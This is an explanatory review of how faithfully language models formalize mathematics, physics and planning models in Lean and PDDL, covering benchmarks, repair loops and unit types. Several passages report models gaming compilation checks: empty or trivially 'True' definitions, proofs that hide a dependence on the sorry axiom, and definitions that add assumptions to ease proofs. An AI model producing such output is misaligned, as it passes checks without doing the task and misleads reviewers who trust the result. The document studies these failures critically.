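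The clearest of the four errors again involves a library convention. Opus 5.5 had to count the essentially different groups with n elements, and represented the elements by `Fin n`, Lean's type for the numbers from 0 to n − 1. When Lean compared two groups, it used the multiplication already defined on `Fin n` instead of the groups' own. All groups therefore looked the same and the count was always 1, but the formula on the other side of the equation gives 2 for n = 4.

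### Does repair change the meaning?

A repair can remove a type error but change the statement's meaning, for example by deleting a hypothesis that contains a misspelt name. Hirtz, Jafarrahmani and colleagues (2026) say in *Sage* that repair guided only by the compiler often drops hypotheses or makes them trivial. Their system therefore also gives the model a critique of the statement's meaning.

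*LeanSide* (2026) documents individual cases. The system translates students' proofs into Lean one step at a time. A student might forget to transpose a matrix and multiply two matrices whose sizes don't fit:

```
A * B      rejected: A and B are both 3 × 2
Aᵀ * B     accepted: 2 × 3 times 3 × 2
```

Mathlib records the size of a matrix in its type, so Lean caught the student's mistake about matrix size. The repair loop then silently corrected it, and the formal text no longer matched what the student wrote. This happened with small errors like this in 12 cases, even though the model was prompted to preserve wrong steps. Overall, experts found 18 unfaithful translations among 1,038 correct steps and 22 among 117 incorrect ones. A reviewer of an engineering model would have the same problem if a repair loop silently corrected an inconsistent requirement.

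It is harder to show that repair causes much of the overall gap. The main evidence comes from *Beyond Compilation*, which ran its agent with every combination of tools:

| GPT-5.2 with | Compiled | Accepted | Compiled but rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tools | 54 | 45 | 9 |
| Lean's error messages | 203 | 127 | 76 |
| Error messages and search | 189 | 132 | 57 |

When GPT-5.2 is given Lean's error messages, the accepted share of compiled statements falls from 83% to 63%. The repairs may have changed what the statements mean. But the additional statements are ones it could not get to compile before, so they are probably harder, and their first drafts may already have had the wrong meaning.

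We can check part of this by following individual statements. Of the 45 statements the criterion accepted when the agent had no tools, eight (18%) were no longer accepted when the agent had error messages. Adding search to an agent that already had error messages lost 25 of 127 accepted statements (20%) and gained 30 others, so the loss of eight is no more than the usual variation between settings.

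In *The Signal-Coverage Matrix*, Dai, Yan and Lin (2026) provide the missing information about the first drafts. They had DeepSeek V4-Pro translate 186 exercises from a corrected version of ProofNet. Claude Opus 4.7 then compared each output with the reference translation. If an output was ill-typed, Claude judged whether its meaning would be right once someone fixed the errors.

| Method | Type-checks, right meaning | Type-checks, wrong meaning | Ill-typed, right meaning | Ill-typed, wrong meaning |
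|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 95 | 16 | 61 | 14 |
| Up to three repairs | 131 | 10 | 41 | 4 |
| First of four drafts to type-check | 131 | 11 | 37 | 7 |

Repair does not seem to change the meaning often. Of the 61 ill-typed drafts with the right meaning, 23 became fully correct and only one ended up in the second column. Of the 14 ill-typed drafts with the wrong meaning, four type-checked after repair but were still wrong, so repair hid errors that the type checker had been blocking. Filtering, in which the model never sees an error message, gave almost the same results.

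Repair can't explain the fall from 16 to 10 in the second column either. Those 16 statements type-checked at the first attempt, so Lean had no errors to report. The model must have started from different drafts in the second run.

Repair sometimes changes a statement's meaning, but these data don't show that it does so often. It seems more common that error messages help a model compile a statement that it had already misunderstood. Very long repairs may be an exception. Dai and colleagues allowed three rounds, whereas the agent in *Beyond Compilation* could take 24 steps. When that agent had error messages, 83% of its runs that took one or two steps ended in an accepted statement, compared with only 11% of runs that took 19 or more. Hard statements need more steps, so this doesn't prove that the long repairs caused the drop, but reviewers can easily use the number of steps to decide which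 statements to read first.

### Five successive failures

Porto (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, describes what happened when a project relied on compilation as its test of success. The project formalizes theorems from research papers to find out whether they are new. Each time Porto blocked one kind of useless output, another appeared:

1. *An empty file.* In the first run, all five outputs were empty, and an empty file compiles. Porto then required at least one definition or theorem.
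2. *A placeholder definition.* A congruent number is a whole number that is the area of a right triangle with rational sides. One output defined the property with `def CongruentNumber := True`, which would make every number congruent. Porto changed the prompt to forbid such definitions.
3. *A definition without the theorem.* For the same paper, the model now defined congruent numbers correctly but left out the theorem about them.
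4. *An unfinished definition.* An output had `sorry` in place of the content of its central definition. A simple ban on `sorry` wouldn't work here, because a statement without a proof has to end in it.
5. *Half of an equivalence.* A paper proved that two conditions are equivalent, but the output stated only that one implies the other.

The later failures are harder to detect automatically. A short program can detect an empty file, but finding that half of the theorem is missing requires a comparison with the paper.

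In a study of ten papers, Porto also read the seven outputs that compiled and judged four of them faithful. In one of the other three, the model replaced a random event with the set of all outcomes, which made the event certain to happen. The sample is too small to estimate a rate, and it is biased because Porto chose the language model for its success on five of the ten papers, including all four with faithful outputs.

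### Errors in the benchmarks

Similar mistakes occur in the benchmarks researchers use to measure progress. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, examined five widely used Lean benchmarks, including miniF2F and ProofNet, using programs they wrote to search for risky patterns. For example, Mathlib defines 2/0 as 0, so one program looks for divisions and reports any statement where it can't prove that the denominator isn't zero.

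The programs produced 4,833 reports on about 10,000 problems. These totals don't show what fraction of the problems are wrong, because they cover 13 overlapping versions of the five benchmarks, a statement can trigger several reports, and some reports are false alarms. In 398 cases, however, a program proved a defect mechanically, for example by finding a counterexample or showing that the hypotheses contradict each other. About half of these cases come from one benchmark, ProverBench, mostly because it declares statements as axioms. Lean accepts an axiom without proof, so a theorem prover could "solve" such a problem by citing the axiom.

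Defects in formal statements can raise or lower a theorem prover's score. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 unprovable statements. Two provers had solved none of the originals; after the corrections, one solved three and the other solved two. But when a formal statement is weaker than the problem it is meant to express, the prover gets credit for solving an easier problem.

ProofNet is the most thoroughly checked benchmark, and further checks have found more errors. Poiroux and colleagues reviewed its 371 statements three times, using manual review, an automatic prover and a search for counterexamples, and found mistakes in 118 (32%). *Ground False* audited 367 statements and judged 204 (56%) unfaithful, including 104 that were false.

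Even the version that Poiroux and colleagues corrected still contains errors. One exercise asks for a proof that 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n is not a whole number. As Dai and colleagues point out, the reference translation has the wrong variable in the sum, so it adds the same fraction n times:

```
intended:   1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n
reference:  1/(n+2) + 1/(n+2) + … + 1/(n+2) = n/(n+2)
```

The result is always less than 1, so the theorem is true but much easier to prove than the exercise. A language model that translates the exercise correctly loses a point when its translation is scored against ProofNet's reference. This matters more now that the best models make few errors of their own.

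### Kinds of error, and what a richer type could catch

The extreme value theorem says that a continuous function on a compact set has a maximum. Mohammad and Sheikh use it to illustrate two common kinds of error. All three of these statements type-check, shown here without the assumptions that K is compact and f is continuous:

```
K.Nonempty → ∃ x ∈ K, ∀ y ∈ K, f y ≤ f x     faithful
             ∃ x ∈ K, ∀ y ∈ K, f y ≤ f x     false if K is empty
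K.Nonempty → ∀ y ∈ K, ∃ x ∈ K, f y ≤ f x     trivial: choose x = y
```

The second statement lacks a hypothesis that the English sentence doesn't mention. The third has its quantifiers in the wrong order, so it means only that every value of f is at most some value of f, which a prover would easily prove.

A type checker is nearly useless against such errors. Mohammad and Sheikh tested this on statements that they had mostly altered on purpose. Type checking detected 7% of the errors in quantifiers, 5% of the dropped hypotheses and 31% of the errors in type conversion. Across all kinds it detected 11%. (The paper's abstract gives 41%, but its table of results lists that figure for a different test, which tries to prove each statement.)

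More informative types would catch some of these errors:

| Kind of error | Example | Could a richer type catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped hypothesis | The compact set may be empty | Yes, if some operation requires the property |
| Contradictory hypotheses | No number below N is a period, with 0 counted as a period | Here yes, if periods must be positive, but not in general |
| Trivial definition | `def CongruentNumber := True` | No |
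| Wrong quantifiers | "For every y there is an x" instead of "there is an x for every y" | No |
| Missing part | One direction of an equivalence | No |
| Library convention | The inverse of a singular matrix is 0 | Yes |

Stricter types help most with errors caused by library conventions. Mathlib's operations accept all numbers of the right type, so authors don't have to prove repeatedly that a denominator isn't zero. But this means a formula can have a value where ordinary mathematics gives it none, or a different value. With natural numbers, 2 − 3 is 0, so the seemingly true claim that n − 5 is less than n fails for n = 0. Declaring n as an integer fixes this. A stricter library could also define a subtraction that requires a proof that the result isn't negative, and Lean would then reject the formula without one.

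The contradictory hypotheses in the table come from an early version of CombiBench, one of the five benchmarks that Ammanamanchi and colleagues examined. To make N the smallest period of a sequence, the statement required that no smaller number be a period. But every sequence repeats after 0 steps, so no sequence could satisfy the condition, and any conclusion followed from it. A type for positive whole numbers would have excluded 0, but types can't rule out contradictions in general, because two well-typed hypotheses can still conflict.

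Whether type-checking catches a dropped hypothesis depends largely on whether anything else in the statement requires the missing property. An author who forgets that a set must be nonempty will probably also forget to choose a type of nonempty sets. Lean can then report an error only if the statement contains an operation that requires a nonempty set, such as a function that returns the maximum of f on K. The faulty version of the extreme value theorem contains no such operation.

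A formal statement that omits one of the textbook's hypotheses can still be true, and more general than the original. Ammanamanchi and colleagues criticise a ProofNet statement about linear maps for omitting the assumption that the space has finite dimension, which they call essential. But the result also holds in infinite dimensions, since every subspace of a vector space has a complement.

Type checking can't catch trivial definitions or wrong quantifiers, because the faulty version has the same type as the right one. For example, defining "congruent number" as `True` type-checks because `True` is a proposition, as is any real definition. Simple checks of the text can still find some of these errors. In one statement from *Beyond Compilation*, a condition began with "for every loop γ" but never mentioned γ again, so it was always true. Ammanamanchi and colleagues have a program that looks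 for such unused variables.

They also recommend switching off a Lean feature that weakens the type check. The feature can treat an undeclared name in a statement as arbitrary and add it as a hidden parameter. Lean would then accept the invented type in `(x : IrratNum)` if the rest of the statement didn't require x to have any particular properties. When the feature is off, Lean reports the unknown name.

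Richer types can also make faithfulness harder to judge. One exercise is to prove that the map from x to (x, 1) is an injective homomorphism, meaning that it respects multiplication and never sends two different elements to the same place. The Lean translation in *Beyond Compilation* stated only that the map is injective, because the map's type already guarantees that it is a homomorphism. Both AI judges gave this translation 10 out of 10, but two of the three human reviewers rejected it because half of the claim seemed to be missing.

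## What happens when language models formalize physics?

Most of the evidence about faithfulness comes from mathematics, where Mathlib already defines nearly every object that a textbook mentions. Physics problems also involve units, approximations and objects that may have no ready definition, such as quantum states. Two projects have tested language models on such problems. In Lean4PHYS, experts wrote the formal statements, using types that record dimensions, and the models only had to prove them. In FormalScience, the models also wrote the statements, under a physicist's supervision.

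### Proving statements about quantities with units

*Lean4Physics* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces LeanPhysBench, a benchmark of 200 statements. Of these, 104 are college-level and 96 come from competitions. The accompanying library, Lean4PHYS, builds on Tao's scalars. It covers the seven SI base dimensions and adds calculus, constants and physical laws, so far mainly for mechanics.

A Lean proof needs a stated claim, so Li and colleagues changed textbook questions such as "find the force" into "prove that the force is such and such". A language model wrote a step-by-step solution to each problem, and the researchers used the physical laws and starting conditions from that solution as hypotheses. One expert then wrote the Lean statement, and at least two experts checked it.

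Eight models had 16 attempts at each proof, and a problem counted as solved if Lean accepted any of them. The researchers ran the test twice, with and without the text of the library in the prompt:

| Model | Solved without the library text | Solved with it |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 2.0% | 6.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 2.0% | 6.5% |
| Kimina-Prover-8B | 9.0% | 12.5% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | 10.0% | 13.0% |
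| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 11.5% | 14.5% |
| GPT-4o | 2.0% | 13.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.0% | 34.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.5% | 39.5% |

(The paper's own table swaps the two overall scores of Qwen3-8B, as its scores by difficulty level show.)

The average gain is 11.75 percentage points, or 11.90 in the conference version of the paper, *Lean4Physics* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The gain varied widely between models. The five small models gained 3 to 4.5 points, while Claude and Gemini gained more than 30.

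Both tests use the same statement to be proved, types included, and differ only in the model's access to the library's definitions and theorems, so this gain doesn't measure how many mistakes the unit types prevent. Unlike large models, small ones mostly can't learn an unfamiliar library from their prompt. Poiroux and colleagues saw a similar effect in research mathematics, where showing GPT-4o the preceding definitions helped much more than filtering did.

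Without the library text, the three provers trained on mathematics did better than the general models, but with it, Claude and Gemini were far ahead. Li and colleagues suspect the provers have overfitted to mathematics. However, GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini solved none of the 34 hardest competition problems, while Kimina-Prover solved three with the library text.

### How a statement can lose its units

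As in Moreira-Rosa's library, the suffix `.val` extracts the bare number from a quantity and so bypasses the dimension check. One sample problem concerns a crate that weighs 500 newtons. A pull of 230 newtons is just enough to start it moving, and the task is to find the coefficient of static friction, the ratio of the greatest friction force to the force pressing the crate on the floor. In simplified form, the Lean statement is:

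```
f n : Force                the friction force and the pressing force
μ   : ℚ                    the coefficient, a plain number
f = 230 • newton
n = 500 • newton
μ = f.val / n.val
goal:  μ = 0.46
```

The answer is right, but Lean no longer checks the dimensions in the line that defines μ. If the author had mistakenly divided by the crate's mass of about 51 kilograms, Lean would accept the resulting line, `μ = f.val / m.val`, which gives a friction coefficient of 230/51, or about 4.5. Without `.val`, the quotient `f / m` has the dimension of an acceleration, so Lean would not accept it as a dimensionless quantity.

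Many uses of `.val` are harmless. Several statements in the benchmark include the hypothesis `0 < m.val` to say that a mass is positive, which doesn't depend on the unit. The proofs also use `.val` constantly, since two quantities of the same dimension are equal exactly when their numbers are. That step is safe because Lean has already checked the dimensions in the statement. A reviewer therefore needs to check only the uses of `.val` in statements, mainly those that combine different quantities.

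The sample about a capacitor gets around the check in another way. Capacitance is charge divided by voltage, and the statement moves this quotient to the type for capacitance with a cast. The cast needs a proof that the two dimensions are equal, but the statement simply assumes this equality as a hypothesis:

```
(h : capacitance_unit = charge_unit - voltage_unit)
(hC : C = (q / V).cast h)
```

Lean accepts a hypothesis without proof. This one is true, so it does no harm. But an author who multiplied charge by voltage could write `charge_unit + voltage_unit` in the hypothesis, and Lean would accept that too. The hypothesis would then be false, and any conclusion would follow from it. Replacing the hypothesis with a proof would prevent this.

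### Wrong numbers of the right dimension

At least two of the eight statements printed in the paper have a numerical error that no dimension check could catch. One of them asks for the electric force on a charge of 5 nanocoulombs. A charge of 1 nanocoulomb is 2 centimetres away, and a charge of −3 nanocoulombs is 4 centimetres away on the same side. Coulomb's law, with a constant of about 9 × 10⁹ in SI units, gives

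```
9×10⁹ · 5×10⁻⁹ · (1×10⁻⁹ / 0.02² − 3×10⁻⁹ / 0.04²) = 2.8×10⁻⁵ newtons
```

The formal statement gives the force as 9 × 10⁻²² / 32 newtons, or about 2.8 × 10⁻²³, which is too small by a factor of 10¹⁸. The library's constant probably has the wrong sign in its exponent, since 9 × 10⁻⁹ instead of 9 × 10⁹ would explain the difference exactly. The statement's dimensions are correct, and Lean accepted a complete proof of it because the theorem follows from the constant as the library defines it.

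The other error is in a problem about an expanding gas. The statement converts two temperatures to kelvins as follows:

```
T₁ = 1.8 · 15 + 273.15      = 300.15 K      15 °C is 288.15 K
T₂ = 1.8 · (−44.5) + 273.15 = 193.05 K      −44.5 °C is 228.65 K
```

The factor 1.8 is used to convert Celsius to Fahrenheit. The pressures in the problem match the standard atmosphere at sea level and at an altitude of 32 kilometres, where the temperatures are 15 °C and −44.5 °C, so the original temperatures were almost certainly in Celsius. With the wrong conversion, the gas expands to 75 times its volume instead of 92 times. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 both proved the wrong result.

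Eight examples can't give an error rate for all 200 statements, but these two errors passed both a dimension check and a review by several experts.

### Is it physics or arithmetic?

Physlib's developers discussed the paper soon after it appeared, in the forum thread *PhysLib* (Josephson, 2025). Tooby-Smith doubted that the samples labeled college-level were at that level. He described one as plugging numbers into a given formula and another as trivially true. The trivial one takes an equation for the tension in a rope as a hypothesis and then asks for a proof of the same equation.

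ZhiKai Pong, another participant, argued that formalizing arithmetic is not the same as formalizing physics. The capacitor problem assumes C = q/V, so only a division is left. Pong thought the physics was in using electromagnetism to derive that charge is proportional to voltage, which would be the aim in Physlib.

Even a sample from the hardest category fits this criticism. It concerns a rope wound around a post, where friction lets a small force hold a much larger one. The physics is a differential equation for the tension, and the mathematical work is to integrate it. The statement includes the differential equation but also assumes its integrated form:

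```
assumed:   log (T_heavy / T_light) = μ · θ
to prove:  n = log (M / m) / (2π · μ)        for n turns, θ = 2π · n
```

The prover only has to substitute and rearrange. If the integration contained a mistake, Lean would not find it.

Pong also questioned what the library contributes. Li and colleagues write that without it, models could use only basic proof commands, and that with it they learned more advanced ones such as `simp` and `norm_num`. Both are standard in Lean and Mathlib, so Pong suspected that a slightly different prompt could have a similar effect. Li and colleagues didn't test a prompt with ordinary Lean advice in place of the library, so their experiment can't rule this out. Moreira-Rosa suggested another explanation for the low scores, that models have seen hardly any Lean code with units in training because so little of it exists.

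Yuxin Li replied a day after Pong's message. She thanked the participants, said that the team was preparing to release its code, and promised to engage more deeply with the discussion, but did not answer the individual objections.

### Later results with small provers

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PhysProver*, avoided the problem of trivial exercises by taking lemmas from Physlib. Their lemmas range from classical mechanics to string theory. They used 2,933 for training and 250 for testing, and enlarged the training set with new statements. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote ten conjectures for each training lemma, and Lean and three provers filtered them:

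```
29,330   conjectures written
 6,971   accepted by Lean as well-formed    (24%)
 2,608   proved within 16 attempts by one of three provers   (9%)
```

The type checker thus rejected three quarters of what a strong model wrote, even though the model could see the lemma and the definitions before it. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did substantially worse. Zhang and colleagues also tried writing the conjectures in ordinary language first and having a translator turn them into Lean, but the success rate was low because physics statements depend on so many earlier definitions. The filter doesn't test whether a conjecture is physically interesting, and a trivial variation on a known lemma can easily pass.

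Reinforcement learning on the combined set raised the score of DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B from 34.0% to 36.4%. The gain is six lemmas out of 250, which could partly be luck. Before this training, the prover was already about as good as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored 34.4%.

In *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, Vamshi and Yang (2026) used LeanPhysBench to test a search method that breaks a proof into smaller goals and makes more attempts at the promising ones. With the library text in the prompt, the method raised the share of problems solved by three small provers by 1.5 to 2.0 percentage points over ordinary sampling. Without the library text, it solved nearly as many problems as ordinary sampling did with the text.

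These gains are small, and the provers are much weaker than current general-purpose models. Newer benchmarks also test other parts of physics. For example, *AxQM* (2026) requires proofs in a library of finite-dimensional quantum mechanics.

### Having models write the statements

Meadows, Zhang and Freitas (2026), in *FormalScience*, describe a procedure that lets one physicist without deep knowledge of Lean produce formal statements and proofs. They used it to build a set of 200 university-level problems, mostly in quantum mechanics and electromagnetism. It has four stages:

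1. GPT-5.1 turns a bare chain of equations into a question and a worked answer. The physicist checks that the two fit together.
2. GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.5 writes the statement and proof in Lean and corrects them until they compile.
3. The model assesses how well the Lean code matches the worked answer. The physicist reads the assessment and either accepts the code or asks for improvements, for at most three rounds.
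4. A program separates the code into one file per problem and compiles each file again.

The work took one physicist a month and cost about $50. All 200 formal proofs compile. But when Meadows and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini to check whether the formal statements preserved the logic of the originals, only 72% passed, the lowest score among seven datasets. ProofNet scored 77.5% and miniF2F 92%.

One weakness of the procedure may be that the physicist judges the model's own account of how well the code matches. Someone who can't read Lean fluently has to rely on that account. Meadows and colleagues mainly blame the formal language, since Lean and Mathlib don't directly support vector calculus or the notation of quantum mechanics.

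### Compiling and preserving the meaning

Meadows and colleagues also had five models translate the 200 statements without human help. Every model had one attempt per statement. Two language models judged whether each output preserved the logic of the original:

| Model | Compiles | Preserves the logic, according to GPT-4.1-mini | Preserves the logic, according to Qwen2.5-Coder-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
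| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 1.0% | 24.0% | 9.0% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-7B | 13.0% | 27.5% | 13.5% |
| Kimina-Autoformalizer-7B | 51.5% | 10.5% | 14.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 4.5% | 73.0% | 12.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 14.5% | 76.5% | 28.0% |

Kimina's output compiled more than three times as often as GPT-5.1's, but the main judge found that it preserved the logic only about a seventh as often. A ranking by compilation alone would put Kimina first, even though it had the lowest score for meaning. Meadows and colleagues conclude that Kimina takes shortcuts, producing code that compiles without capturing the physics. GPT-5.1's output, by contrast, usually seems to express the intended meaning but contains mistakes in Lean.

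The judges scored outputs whether or not they compiled, and Lean rejects most of the outputs counted in GPT-5.1's 76.5%. At most 29 of its 200 outputs (14.5%) both compile and preserve the logic, compared with at most 21 of 200 (10.5%) for Kimina. The paper doesn't report how many outputs did both, but GPT-5.1's lead in usable statements could be much smaller than its lead in preserving the logic.

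Meadows and colleagues found a correlation of about zero across models between the compilation rate and the average score for quality and meaning. They call this a trade-off, which is too strong. In a trade-off, models whose output compiles more often would preserve the meaning less often, so the correlation would be negative. A correlation near zero implies only that the compilation rate doesn't help predict the other score, and with so few models even that is uncertain.

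The absolute scores are even less certain because no human checked them. One judge scored GPT-OSS-20B at 73.0% and the other at 12.5%. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, usually the stricter judge, is a small model that was also one of the models tested. Both judges ranked GPT-5.1 first.

Better use of error messages can raise the compilation rate without lowering the score for meaning. When GPT-OSS-20B worked as an agent with up to 25 rounds of correction, the share of its outputs that compiled rose from 4.5% to 31.0%, and the main judge's score for logic stayed at about 73%. Dai and colleagues also found that repair rarely changes the meaning of a statement.

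### Four ways for the physics to disappear

Meadows and colleagues examined how the finished set of 200 proofs differs from the original physics. They call these differences *drift* and distinguish four kinds, several of which can occur in one proof.

| Kind of drift | What changes | How common |
|---|---|---|
| Notational collapse | A simpler mathematical object replaces a physical one | More than 75% of the proofs in quantum mechanics |
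| Abstraction elevation | An assumption or a general algebraic fact replaces a calculation | About 25% of all proofs |
| Proof strategy substitution | The claim is the same, but the proof takes another route | About a third of all proofs |
| Implicit premise selection | Unstated assumptions become explicit hypotheses | About 25% of all proofs |

*Notational collapse* can remove the part of a theory that makes it quantum mechanics. One of the 200 problems concerns a vibrating particle, whose position q and momentum p are operators. The order in which operators act matters, and in suitable units they satisfy qp − pq = i. The problem expands the "number operator", which counts quanta of energy:

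```
N = ½ (q − ip)(q + ip) = ½ (q² + p² + i(qp − pq))

operators, with qp − pq = i:         N = ½ (q² + p²) − ½
complex numbers, with qp − pq = 0:   N = ½ (q² + p²)
```

The Lean version declares q and p as complex numbers. Its expansion is formally correct, but the term with qp − pq is always zero for numbers, so the ½ it should contribute is missing. That ½ is the energy the particle keeps even in its lowest state, one of the best-known differences between quantum and classical physics. Adding qp − pq = i as a hypothesis wouldn't repair the statement, because the hypothesis is false for complex numbers and would make every conclusion provable. Instead, q and p must have a type whose multiplication depends on the order.

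*Abstraction elevation* leaves the physics in the hypotheses. One problem derives Gauss's law for gravity, which relates the gravitational field on a closed surface to the mass inside it. The derivation integrates an equation over the volume and then applies the divergence theorem, which turns the volume integral into a surface integral. The Lean version represents each integral by a single real number:

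```
assume   V₁ = 4πG · V₂      the equation, already integrated
assume   S  = V₁            the divergence theorem
prove    S  = 4πG · V₂
```

Lean verified only that one can substitute one equation into another. The letters could stand for prices.

*Proof strategy substitution* is usually harmless, because the statement keeps its original meaning. It matters only to someone checking a particular derivation, such as a student's or a paper's. *Implicit premise selection* is often an improvement, because it states conditions that physicists leave out, such as that a denominator isn't zero. But only 2% had this drift alone.

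### How a derivation became x − 0 = x

The clearest case of abstraction elevation starts from a standard result about electric potential energy. A charge q at a distance r from some other charges has the energy U = qφ(r), where φ is the electric potential and is zero at infinity. To derive this, one calculates the work that the electric force does as the charge moves from r to infinity. In one dimension, the force is −q times the slope of the potential:

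```
U = ∫ from r to ∞ of (−q · φ′(x)) dx
  = q · φ(r) − q · φ(∞)
  = q · φ(r)                            because φ(∞) = 0
```

The derivation uses the relation between force and potential, an integral over an infinite distance, and the condition that the potential vanishes at infinity. The Lean theorem is:

```
theorem C3 (q r : ℝ) (phi : ℝ → ℝ) :
    q * (phi r - 0) = q * phi r
```

The proof cites the Mathlib lemma `sub_zero` (x − 0 = x). The theorem contains no force, integral or infinity. It replaces φ(∞) with 0 from the start, instead of assuming that the potential approaches 0. Since `phi` can be any function, the theorem also holds when `phi` is not a potential, for example when it is a temperature.

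A faithful version would take the force law and the limit of φ as hypotheses and conclude that the integral equals qφ(r). Mathlib has the integrals and limits needed for this in one dimension, so missing notation only partly explains the failure. The full problem, with a path through three-dimensional space, needs more preparation.

Dimension types would not have revealed the missing integral in the Lean theorem either. If `q` were declared as a charge and `phi` as a function that returns a voltage, both sides would be energies. All the examples that Meadows and colleagues print use plain numbers or abstract vectors for physical quantities, so Lean does not check their dimensions.

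Some proofs keep more of the physics. One concerns the work needed to move a mass from a distance r₀ to infinity against gravity. The Lean version starts with the integral already evaluated up to a distance R, as GMm(1/r₀ − 1/R), and proves that this approaches GMm/r₀ as R grows, so Lean checked the limit but not the integration.

### An error that only a proof could expose

A faithful formalization can reveal mistakes in physics. *Formalizing the stability of the two Higgs doublet model potential into Lean* (Tooby-Smith, 2026) reports one in a widely cited 2006 paper by Maniatis and colleagues. The two-Higgs-doublet model adds a second Higgs field to the Standard Model of particle physics. Its *potential* assigns an energy to each combination of values of the two fields. The model is stable only if this energy has a lower bound, and the 2006 paper gives a condition that is supposed to determine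 whether it does.

After a change of variables, the potential has the form

```
V = K · J₂(k) + K² · J₄(k)
```

Here K is a positive number that measures the overall size of the fields, and k is a vector of length at most 1 that describes how they relate to each other. The functions J₂ and J₄ depend on the parameters of the model. For a fixed k, the energy V has a lower bound as K varies if J₄ is positive, or if J₄ is zero and J₂ is not negative. The 2006 paper claims that the model is stable if and only if this condition holds for every k.

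The condition is necessary but not sufficient. If J₄ is positive and J₂ is negative, the lowest energy for a given k is −J₂²/(4J₄), and this value may have no lower bound as k varies. In Tooby-Smith's counterexample, J₂ = k₂ and J₄ = (1 − k₁)². We can follow what happens along the vectors k = (cos θ, −sin θ, 0) as the angle θ shrinks:

| θ | Lowest energy for this k |
|---|---|
| 1 | −0.84 |
| 0.1 | −100 |
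| 0.01 | −10,000 |
| 0 | 0 |

Every row has a finite lowest energy, so the condition holds, but no number lies below all the possible energies. The paper had in effect exchanged two quantifiers:

```
the 2006 condition:   for every k there is a bound c with V ≥ c
stability:            there is a bound c with V ≥ c for every k
```

The attempt to formalize the argument exposed this error, because the step from the condition to stability has no valid proof. Type checking did not expose it, since the false claim is a well-formed statement. The parameters in Tooby-Smith's code are plain real and complex numbers, so Lean had no dimensions to check, and the two conditions are equally consistent in their dimensions anyway. Tooby-Smith then proved in Lean that the counterexample satisfies the condition and is unstable. He also proved a corrected condition, which requires a single constant that works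 for every k.

He did this work without extensive use of AI. A language model with the habits that Meadows and colleagues describe could easily have missed the error. If it had assumed that the paper's condition was equivalent to stability, as the proof of Gauss's law assumed the divergence theorem, everything after that would have compiled.

The practical damage is probably small. The error affects only potentials on the border between stable and unstable, and many physicists use a simpler test that remains valid. Tooby-Smith believes this is the first non-trivial error in a physics paper found through formalization. He had chosen the paper because he expected it to be correct, and it was among the first research papers that anyone tried to formalize. He worries that the literature may contain many more such errors. One case can't establish how many, but it is a good reason to check other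 papers.

### Reviewed and lightly reviewed code in Physlib

A file that compiles may contain a careful result or a disguised x − 0 = x, so people who build on a library need to know who has read its definitions. Physlib therefore keeps two collections in one repository. According to Krippendorf and colleagues, including Tooby-Smith, who started the project, the core library emphasises human review, physical documentation, readability and reuse. PhyslibAlpha reviews contributions less strictly and is better suited to large AI-assisted formalizations. Projects with strict standards, such as Mathlib and the core of Physlib, often close low-quality contributions written by AI.

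Krippendorf and colleagues distinguish two reasons to trust a definition. Someone other than its author may have reviewed it, or many later results may use it successfully, which would be unlikely if it were wrong. AI-written libraries often lack independent review because they grow too fast for anyone to read. Anthropic's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem, for instance, has 13 million lines.

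A proof needs much less of this trust because Lean checks it against a fixed statement, but compiling is not quite enough. Vamshi and Yang audited every proof their provers found. On PutnamBench, some proofs compiled and contained no visible `sorry` but still depended on the axiom behind it. When the provers had 128 attempts per problem, the audit removed 19 such proofs from the results of their search with DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B and eight from ordinary sampling. These proofs are easy to detect because Lean can list every axiom a proof depends on.

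There is no such list of the ways a definition can be wrong. Krippendorf and colleagues report that models may define a narrower object than the one intended in the source, or add assumptions that make the later proofs easier. Another common failure is a theorem named after a physical law whose proof merely unfolds a definition that already contains the law. Each of these is valid Lean, and because AI produces it so easily, authors have little pressure to read it.

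They do expect AI to help with reviewing, for example by comparing a proposed definition with reference books before an expert sees it. Users would then have to trust the AI reviewer instead, which reduces the problem without removing it. For now, volunteers do most of the reviewing. Mathlib has an organization that pays people to review contributions, but Physlib does not.

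## How well do such checks work on planning models and system specifications?

A world model of a warehouse or a network protocol lists the states the system can be in and the actions that lead from one state to another, and it may contain no physical equations. Researchers have tested language models on two languages for writing such models. PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, has types for objects. TLA+, which companies such as Amazon and Microsoft use to specify distributed systems, has no static types.

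### What PDDL's types reject

A PDDL model consists of two files. The *domain* file describes how the world works by declaring types of object, *predicates* (facts that can be true or false of objects) and actions. Each action has *preconditions*, which must hold before it can happen, and *effects*, which are the facts it makes true or false. The *problem* file lists particular objects, an initial state and a goal. A program called a planner then searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal.

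This is most of a domain for a delivery van:

```
(:types van parcel place)
(:predicates (van-at ?v - van ?x - place)
             (parcel-at ?p - parcel ?x - place)
             (in ?p - parcel ?v - van))

(:action load
  :parameters   (?p - parcel ?v - van ?x - place)
  :precondition (and (van-at ?v ?x) (parcel-at ?p ?x))
  :effect       (and (in ?p ?v) (not (parcel-at ?p ?x))))

(:action drive
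  :parameters   (?v - van ?from - place ?to - place)
  :precondition (van-at ?v ?from)
  :effect       (and (van-at ?v ?to) (not (van-at ?v ?from))))
```

A third action, `unload`, reverses `load`. Here are four mistakes that a language model could make:

| Mistake | Type check |
|---|---|
| `(parcel-at ?v ?x)` | Rejected, because `?v` is a van |
| `(in ?v ?p)` | Rejected, because the arguments are in the wrong order |
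| `(van-at ?v ?to)` as the precondition of `drive` | Accepted, because `?to` is also a place |
| `drive` without `(not (van-at ?v ?from))` | Accepted |

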